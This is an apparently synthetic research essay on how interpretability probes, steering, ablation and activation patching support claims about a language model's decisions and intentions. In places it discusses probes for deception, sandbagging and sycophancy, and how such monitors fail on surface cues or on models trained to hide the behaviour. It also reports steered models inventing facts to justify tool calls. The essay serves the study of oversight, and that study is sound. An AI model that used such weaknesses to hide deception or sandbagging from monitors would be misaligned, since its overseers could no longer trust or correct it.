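# What narrow interpretability experiments can show about a language model's intentions

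## What probes and interventions measure, and the claim at issue

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output from its input. In language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers examine the numbers inside the network, work out what information they carry, and change some of them to see how the text changes. This often works well in small controlled tasks. For example, a researcher can predict from the internal numbers alone which option a model will pick, or which word it will write at the end of a line. Researchers may then say that the model had decided, was planning, or intended something. The question here is how far the experiments support such descriptions.

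### Activations and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and after each layer it holds one vector (a list of numbers, usually thousands of them) for every token position in the text. That vector is the activation at that layer and position. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form that comes down to this:

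new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which most of the experiments below read or alter. Each position receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. The activation at the last token of a prompt therefore exists before the model starts its answer, which makes it a natural place to look for a choice the model has not yet expressed.

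A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while leaving the model itself alone. They run the model on many inputs, save the activation at one layer and position each time, and attach a label: 1 if the model went on to refuse the request, say, and 0 if it complied. A logistic probe then computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds b, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and the researchers test the probe on cases left out of training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on the method, claims only that a probe measures how well a flat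 boundary can separate the classes at a given layer.

An even simpler method is to average the activations in each class, subtract one average from the other, and use the resulting vector v as the direction along which to score new cases. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) turns this difference-of-means direction into a classifier by keeping v fixed and fitting only b.

Taking the difference between class averages and training a logistic probe can give different directions. Suppose a model's activations have just two numbers. Before three refusals they are (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2), and before three compliant answers they are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The class averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so v = (2, 0), because the classes differ on average only in the first number. Scoring by v works fairly well, but it gives the same score to (2, 0), a refusal, and (2, 2), a compliant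 answer. A logistic probe with w = (2, −2) and b = −2 separates all six cases. Every refusal gets a total of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and every compliant answer gets −2, or 0.12. The probe puts as much weight on the second number as on the first, even though the classes have the same average there, because some unrelated variation raises both numbers equally and subtracting the second from the first cancels it.

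*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general relationship between w and v. For a standard kind of linear probe, w equals the difference between the class means multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. So w is a filter tuned to separate the classes despite the noise, while v is the direction along which the classes differ. The two point in the same direction when the variation within the classes is equal in every direction.

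Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. The toy data contain nine pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer. The logistic probe ranks all nine correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0. The difference-of-means probe ranks eight correctly and ties one, for 0.94. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't be used alone to set the threshold for an alarm. If refusals are rare, a probe with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

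### Changing the activations

A probe shows that a classifier can find information in a model's activations, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. To test that, researchers alter the computation while it runs.

In steering, they add a vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the shift, and a negative α reverses its direction. In the toy model, adding v once moves (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) exactly onto the three refusal activations. If the model now refuses requests it used to accept, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more, because an added vector may change several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model would not normally use.

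Ablation removes something instead. The crude versions overwrite an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. A finer version deletes a single direction w and leaves the rest:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the toy model, the effect of an ablation depends heavily on which direction is deleted. Deleting the difference-of-means direction leaves both classes at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), so no classifier can tell them apart. Deleting the logistic probe's direction instead moves the refusals to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and leaves the compliant cases where they were, so a new probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.78. For this reason, some researchers repeatedly fit a new probe and delete its direction. Even then, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model wasn't using the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge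 from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found a difference between the two kinds of direction in real models. It compared interventions along directions from several sorts of probe, and the difference-of-means directions clearly affected the models' output more than the logistic ones, though less consistently in early layers.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard procedure. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the activation at one layer overwritten by the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this across the network shows where the identity of the landmark affects the answer. The choice of prompts determines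 what the experiment tests. If the saved activations come from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the landmark stays the same and patching tests the effect of the sentence's language.

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour and a corrupted version does not. Copying an activation from the intact run into the corrupted one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If an output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not bring the output back, but corrupting A alone breaks it. An experimenter who ran only the restoring test would wrongly dismiss A.

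### A ladder of claims

All these tools measure separability and changes in output. Statements about decisions or intentions are interpretations of those measurements, and some are much stronger than others. The six claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest and illustrated with a hypothetical model that buys supplies for a company and must choose between supplier A and supplier B.

1. The information is decodable. Before the model answers, a probe can predict from its activations that it will name A.
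2. The model uses the information. Altering that part of the activation changes which supplier the model names, in the way the researchers predicted. This adds causal dependence.
3. It is a decision, meaning a settled selection of one available action in one situation. This adds that B was open to the model, and that the state marks the selection itself and not, for instance, how often A's name appears in the prompt or a leaning that later reasoning could easily overturn.
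4. It belongs to a plan, a representation of a later output or state that shapes the steps leading to it. The model opens its memo with delivery times because the memo is going to end by recommending A.
5. It is an intention, a state that directs action towards an outcome, resists reconsideration and constrains other plans. When the order form fails, the model looks for another way to buy from A, and it avoids commitments that would rule A out. Accounts of intention differ on which of these features are required.
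6. The intention is general. It persists across situations and explains choices in settings where nobody measured it, such as how the model summarises a news story about A.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for the lower part of the ladder. It sorts interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals, and argues that evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. For example, a successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Intervening on the layer can show that changing it changes refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't establish that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot check of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues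 judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That result depended on mapping verbs such as "encodes" onto levels of the hierarchy, and they attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. If readers can so easily mistake "decodable" for "used", the step from "used" to "intended" needs at least as much care.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches an experiment to each of three conditions for calling a state a representation. A probe tests whether the state carries the information. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers remove it and check whether performance falls. To test whether the state can be wrong, they correct it towards the true label and check whether performance improves.

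Showing that a model uses a component does not show that the component encodes a decision. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, because the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. If steering makes the purchasing model switch from A to B, the vector may have changed the selection directly, or it may have changed an estimate of A's price, which then changed the selection. To tell these accounts apart, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the component's supposed role in advance and using it to predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

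People want to know whether a model has a general intention to deceive because that would help them predict its behavior. A false statement from a model can come from ignorance, from a role the user asked it to play, from a habit of agreeing, or from an aim to mislead, and the sentence may be the same in every case. An overseer who finds a mistake about A's prices learns little about how the model will behave in next week's safety audit, but would learn a great deal from finding a general intention to deceive. Barez and colleagues name intentions hidden from the output, including deception, as a main reason to look inside models, and the hope of detecting such intentions also motivates efforts to train probes for deception.

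Experiments begin with constrained tasks. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) uses the choice whether to call an external tool because it is binary and easy to interpret. A probe needs labels, and anyone can check whether a model called a tool, but whether it meant to deceive is exactly what is in dispute. Narrow tasks also allow pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small variations at the exploratory stage because they reveal what each component tracks. Most methods for tracing a computation explain a single token, so behaviour that unfolds over pages of text is much harder to analyse. However, a patching result applies only to the prompts in the experiment, and Heimersheim and Nanda are explicit that it does not show how the model behaves outside them.

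### Three kinds of generalisation

"Does it generalise?" can mean at least three things, and a result may pass on one and fail on another.

The weakest requirement is that a result still hold when the same task is reworded. A probe can succeed by detecting a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that happens to correlate with the label. If every request that the toy model refused contained the word "weapon", a probe for refusal might only be detecting that word. Testing the probe on the same requests rephrased without the word would reveal this.

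A harder test is whether a result transfers to new tasks and situations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark checked for this in their study of "truth directions", which separate true from false statements in LLaMA-2 models, by training on some types of statement and testing on others. *MURANO* (2026), a software framework for such experiments, instead replicated one of their interventions on the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding the direction to false statements closed 0.88 of the gap between the model's scores for "true" and "false", compared with 0.85 in the original. This is evidence that the original result is reliable, but it doesn't show how widely the direction applies.

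A direction that tracks truthfulness across many domains may be poor at steering behaviour. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some truth directions that hold across domains and others specific to one domain, and the specific ones were considerably better at changing behaviour. Evidence from interventions can also weaken in new situations. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models to classify strings of brackets and found that the effect of an ablation on familiar data correlated only weakly with its effect on unfamiliar data. Those models were far simpler than a commercial assistant, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in assistants, but claims about general intentions would need evidence that holds in unfamiliar situations.

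The remaining question is whether a finding holds in other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers study particular trained models without a clear idea of the population those models represent, and that it is unclear what would count as finding the same mechanism twice. Two mechanisms might match in their function, their position in the network, when they form during training, their relations to other components, or their geometry. He compared one of the simplest known components, attention heads that attend to the preceding token, across small models of four sizes with nine random starts each. The heads consistently emerged after roughly two billion tokens of training. Their position varied considerably more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes.

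## From a readable signal to a state the model uses

A successful probe supports only the weakest claim, that some information can be decoded from the model's activations. Even this claim can be wrong, because the probe may have found something other than the property it is meant to detect. If the activations do encode the property, the model still may not use it.

### Surface cues

In one well-studied case, researchers train linear probes to detect malicious intent in prompts. This intent is the prompt writer's, not the model's, but researchers use the same method to look for a model's own intentions. The probes often seem to separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) began with probes that had an AUROC of 1.0 and then removed the words that best predicted the label. The AUROC fell below 0.10 across several models.

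An AUROC of 0.10 is far below the chance level of 0.5. The probe scores the malicious prompt above the harmless one in only 10 of every 100 pairs, so reversing its scores would give a detector with an AUROC of 0.90. The edited prompts must still differ systematically, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe relies on. This could happen if the editing removes every alarming word from the malicious prompts while some harmless ones keep an occasional "attack" or "kill". A probe that in effect counts such words would then rank the harmless prompts higher.

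Removing words has a weakness as a test, though, because it can also remove the intent. "How do I build a bomb?" without the word "bomb" is no longer a malicious request, so even a perfect detector of intent should not flag it. Pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent are more informative. *The Illusion of Intent* also used such pairs and found further weaknesses in standard probes. In a preliminary pilot, probes trained on pairs did substantially better.

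Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes with at least 98.6% accuracy on the original data classified only 8 to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly, calling most of them malicious. Accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100% when GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests to remove the typical instruction pattern. So the probes were responding to phrasing as well as to vocabulary. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, did almost as well as the probes on the original data, with most accuracies above 95%.

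The same probes also missed real attacks when the data changed. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% accuracy on data like its training data to 0.4% on a different collection of malicious prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three smaller models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes don't use this understanding. The models' answers suggest that they can recognise attacks that probes miss on new data. But Wang and colleagues report no answers for the rewritten prompts, so it is unclear whether the models would have passed the bread test.

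Probes for a model's own behaviour have similar problems. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as a system prompt or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. The study also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. This is worrying if probes are meant to detect what the text does not reveal.

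Some evidence points the other way. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports that a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, including versions without safety training, and that 100 labelled examples per class are enough to fit the direction. This separation could still rest on surface cues, but more varied training data does seem to help probes generalise. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) repeatedly trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one left out. On a Llama model the average AUROC was 0.90, or 0.94 when the prompt ended with an added line about intent, so the wording around a prompt also matters. These scores are far better than the near-total failures after training on a single source, but they don't show what the probes detect. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust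 Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) still found probes flagging harmless discussions of game strategy.

A better approach is to design the data so that obvious cues don't reveal the answer. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied whether a person who shares something they made wants praise or criticism. Both versions of a message ended with the same words, such as "I finished the birdhouse", and only an earlier sentence indicated what the sender wanted. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each wish and always tested on phrasings left out of training. A classifier given only the words scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the label, the probe scored 100% even at layer 6. The gradual rise in the careful version suggests that the model works out the sender's wish as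 it processes the message.

One cue remained, because only senders who wanted criticism gave an instruction ("be blunt"), so Kwon ran a variation in which both kinds of sender gave one. The probe still scored 90 to 100% across four models, compared with 69% for the words alone. This is good evidence that the sender's wish can be decoded, at least for this contrast.

### How much of the work the probe does

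A powerful probe may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. "Cat" might get the label for a verb, and it would keep that label wherever it appeared. No grammatical knowledge helps with such a task, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

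selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

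Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can change which layer looks most informative. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there.

Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test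 had ranked it the most selective. This may be because random labels depend on word identity, which the activations contain, so success on the control task doesn't come entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of extracting the information as well as the final accuracy.

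Control tasks guard against memorisation but not against surface cues. A probe that detects the word "bomb" would do well on real labels and badly on shuffled ones, so it would look highly selective. The control has to target the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Patching worked more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

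### Information the model does not use

Even if a probe passes all these tests and the property is decodable, the network may encode it without using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in the networks' sentence vectors, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For one type of network, the probe reached 78.4%, compared with 80.4% when the network's training data had contained both tenses. For another type, the scores were 82.2% and 82.4%.

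Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy was much lower, around 60 to 64%, but still above chance. Whether tense could help with the task again made little difference.

They also built an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors kept less of this irrelevant information. These networks were tiny by current standards and were not transformers, but a modern model has much larger activations, so it has more room for information it doesn't need.

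In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT, an early transformer, uses information about a grammatical property. They repeatedly trained linear probes for the property and deleted the directions the probes found from BERT's activations, until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. Deleting anything from an activation may do damage, so they compared the results with those from deleting an equal number of random directions.

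| Property of the word | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction before (%) | After deleting the property (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Whether it starts a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

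BERT clearly uses part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues deleted it from BERT's activations, word-prediction accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with only about 4 when they deleted random directions. A probe found phrase boundaries with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting them did not hurt word prediction. Deleting grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy to 7%, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because random deletion lowered it to 12%. The deletion removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and hardly any model would work after that. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction.

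Elazar and colleagues deleted the information about phrase boundaries at the last layer, so BERT may have used it earlier. In this test, BERT could also see the word it was supposed to predict, which explains its 94% accuracy before deletion. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly, though far less than the probe's accuracy suggests.

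### What interventions add and what they leave open

Kwon's study shows the same gap in newer models and a way to close it. The probe detected perfectly when a sender wanted praise, but Qwen2.5-3B respected that wish only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Two of the other five models in the main comparison had a similar gap. Steering with the difference-of-means direction at layer 24, where the probe worked best, failed, and stronger steering tended to produce even more unwanted feedback. Steering with a logistic direction at layer 30, which Kwon found by searching across layers, raised the rate from 65% to 98%. Kwon changed both the layer and the type of direction, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

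A search like this can find a direction that works by luck. To check for this, Kwon chose the layer and strength using half of the shared objects and measured the effect on the other half, where the improvement persisted. Like other steering results, this result doesn't show that the model relied on the direction before the intervention, and the frequent unwanted feedback suggests that often it didn't. To support the claim that a model normally uses some information, steering must be combined with tests that remove that information from ordinary runs.

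The strength of the push matters too. In the toy model of refusals, adding the vector (2, 0) once gave activations that occur before refusals. Adding it ten times to (0, 0) gives (20, 0), far from anything the model produces by itself, so we may learn little from its behaviour there about how it normally refuses. In Kwon's experiment, the text became less coherent beyond a certain strength. Even at the strength that worked, the push towards praise could override an explicit request for criticism. Patching reduces the problem because the inserted activation comes from a real run. But the rest of the network is still processing a different prompt, so the combination may never arise naturally.

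A causally effective vector can also be narrower than its name suggests. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task it would otherwise infer from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will continue with "dirty". If the examples are scrambled pairs such as "house → cold", it has no pattern to follow. Opiełka and colleagues took the average output of each attention head (a unit that moves information between token positions) on intact prompts, patched it into scrambled ones, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads.

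They did this for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect, in four models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. The vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, whereas a function vector that encoded "antonym" as such should point in roughly the same direction in every format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles.

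In one of their steering tests, they gave the model a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave 49% probability to the first part of *salé*, the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". An antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for the opposite of salty. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts had begun with a bracket. All three vectors came from heads with a demonstrated causal effect on antonym tasks, but only one produced the English antonym.

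Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even in different formats. Vectors built from these heads raised "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points. But the vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, and patching did not identify these heads as causes of the behaviour. The two sets of heads shared at most four of their top 20 in any model. So the heads that represented a relation most abstractly were mostly not the ones that caused the answers.

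The causal heads seem to matter across formats while carrying different content in each. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they found some of the same heads each time, though the effects on multiple-choice prompts were very small. Choices may not behave exactly like antonyms, but a similar mistake would be easy to make with the purchasing model from the ladder. Steering with a vector taken from prompts that list the suppliers as (a) and (b) may make the model write "(a" without making it favour supplier A. Testing the vector in a memo without lettered options would help distinguish these two effects.

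### Reverse inference

Experiments usually begin with a known state and look for a signal, but using a probe as a detector requires inferring the state from the signal. Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain scans. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack called this step reverse inference. A brain area may become active when people process language, but it may also respond to many other tasks. Its activity is good evidence of language processing only if the area is active much less often during other tasks. Using a database of published studies, Poldrack estimated that activity in Broca's area, known for its role in language, would raise the probability that a person was doing a language task from 50% to only about 69%.

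Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / [P(signal | state) × P(state) + P(signal | no state) × P(no state)]

Suppose a model is in some state in one of every 1,000 cases, and a probe detects 95% of those cases but gives false alarms in 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 involve the state, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the remaining 99,900, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7%, are correct. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5% in a new setting, the probe will give 4,995 false alarms, and only about 1.9% of all its alarms will be correct.

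Experimenters usually test probes in the laboratory on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. With that balance and the original error rates, 99% of the same probe's alarms are correct. Outside the laboratory, a smaller share are correct because the state is much rarer, even though the probe's error rates are the same. Nobody knows how rare a state like an intention to deceive is.

False alarms can also increase by much more than this example assumes. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, and got false alarms in 40 to 80% of cases. At a rate of 40%, with the other numbers unchanged, only about 0.2% of alarms would be correct. A high AUROC does little to rule out this problem. *Prompted to Discriminate* compared two endings for its prompts, one that named malicious intent and one that only asked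 for a choice between A and B. On the Llama model, the AUROC was almost the same, 0.936 and 0.934. But with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the detection rate for malicious prompts was about 28 percentage points higher with the ending about intent.

A second probe could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. At the original rates, when both probes flagged a case, they would be right about 90% of the time. But two probes that both respond to the word "kill" will tend to raise the same false alarms. Causal evidence from steering doesn't solve this problem either, because a direction that can produce deception could still be active in many honest answers.

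Brain imaging also provides a precedent for decoding intentions. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people in a scanner to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers, which appeared several seconds later. A classifier identified the choice with about 70% accuracy (chance was 50%) from patterns of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the delay. After the numbers appeared, participants revealed their choice by selecting an answer. The possible answers were in random positions on the screen, so participants could not prepare a particular button press in advance.

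This is good evidence that a covert choice was decodable before the person acted on it. Haynes and colleagues did not alter the brain activity, so they did not show that the decoded pattern caused the choice. The classifier also had only two possible outputs. It would have output "add" or "subtract" even for someone thinking about something unrelated, and it could have output "add" because of evidence against subtraction rather than evidence for addition. The researchers could reasonably call the decoded state an intention because they had asked people to form one, which people are known to be able to do. An experimenter can give a language model the same instruction and check its answer in the same way, but cannot assume that the model forms an intention in between, because that is the question being investigated.

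## Decisions that can be read before a model reasons

The third claim on the ladder is that a state inside the model is a decision, a settled choice of one available action in one situation. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, so researchers have looked for the decision in the activations just before that text begins. If the decision is already there, the reasoning may only justify what the model was going to do anyway.

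A probe could predict the choice at that point without detecting a decision, though. It might detect a propensity to choose one action more often than another. Suppose the purchasing model recommends supplier A in 14 of 20 runs on the same prompt. The activation at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so it is the same in all 20 runs, apart from rounding, and can't be used to tell which runs will end with A. The probe might also detect something else that forecasts the outcome, such as that the order is too complicated for the model, which will default to the first supplier on the list. Or it might detect what the task requires. If only A has the goods in stock, a probe that detects this fact will predict the choice of any competent buyer.

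Even if all 20 runs end with A, the model may not have chosen A before it started reasoning. The answer to 387 × 46 is also fixed by the question, but someone working it out on paper doesn't know it before starting.

### Predicting tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Each case in the first benchmark, When2Call, has a user's request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response is to call a tool (about 57% of cases), answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the tools can't do the job. The second benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that a listed tool can satisfy and one with requests that no listed tool fits.

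They recorded whether each model called a tool and trained logistic probes to predict this from activations at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it. Before the first reasoning token, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1.0 again by the end. The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases. If two unrelated probes each predicted a tool call 57% of the time, they would agree in about 51% of cases, so the relationship is strong, but the reasoning could still change the outcome in a fair number of cases.

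Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. It could also arise because the activation 5% of the way into the reasoning partly reflects whatever word the model is writing, whereas just before the reasoning, the model is at the same point in the format in every case. Later positions can still draw on the earlier activation through attention, so a lower score at one position doesn't show that the model has dropped or reconsidered its choice.

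To test for a causal role, the team steered both models towards and away from tool calls with a difference-of-means vector. They tried three steering strengths on 100 held-out cases in each direction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the strongest steering changed the action. GLM-Z1-9B had no non-reasoning mode in their setup.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented, with reasoning (%) | Calls induced, with reasoning (%) | Calls prevented, without reasoning (%) | Calls induced, without reasoning (%) |
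|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 | n/a | n/a |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 | n/a | n/a |

As a control, the models were also steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, judging statements true or false. This changed the action in 0% of cases for every model and benchmark. So the original direction has something to do with tool calls, and its effect isn't just the result of disturbing the network. But the effect is uneven. On When2Call, steering stopped GLM-Z1-9B from calling a tool in 10% of cases at the weakest setting and 11% at the strongest, which was three times as strong.

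In all eight comparisons, the model had also written more reasoning without steering on the cases that flipped than on those that did not, though in one comparison the difference was tiny. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the cases in which steering induced a call had averaged 420 tokens of reasoning without steering, compared with 158 for the cases in which it did not. If the model reasons longer when a choice is less settled, steering mostly changed choices that were still fairly open. That would fit a mixture of settled choices and leanings. In their methods, Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the direction as a proxy for the model's "latent propensity" to call a tool, which is more cautious than the word "decision" used elsewhere in the paper.

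### Do the reasons come after the choice?

The paper reports a case in which steering changed both Qwen3-4B's action and the reasoning it wrote. The user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and called the tool.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the steered and unsteered responses and put each pair into one of six categories. Two of the categories describe rationalising. In one, the model invents facts, default values or user wishes, and in the other, it admits an obstacle but dismisses it on weak grounds. Where both judges agreed, 156 of the 161 tool calls that steering induced fell into these two categories. Of the 88 calls that steering prevented, only 4 did. The model hesitated at length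 or wavered in 61 of the prevented calls and argued fluently for the new action in the remaining 23.

This asymmetry suggests that the task accounts for part of the result. A model that calls a tool without a suitable purpose or the necessary details has to make something up to fill in the call, while a model that doesn't call the tool only has to express doubts. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their labels.

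The timing of the intervention is a harder problem. The vector came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers added it while the model processed the prompt and throughout the text that followed. Steering may have changed the choice first, with the reasoning then justifying it, or it may have changed the reasoning, which then led to the other action. In another case, Qwen3-4B normally looked up a unisex salon in Pleasanton straight away. Under steering, it wrote at length about the user not having named a state, then asked for more details. That text could as easily have caused the new action as justified it.

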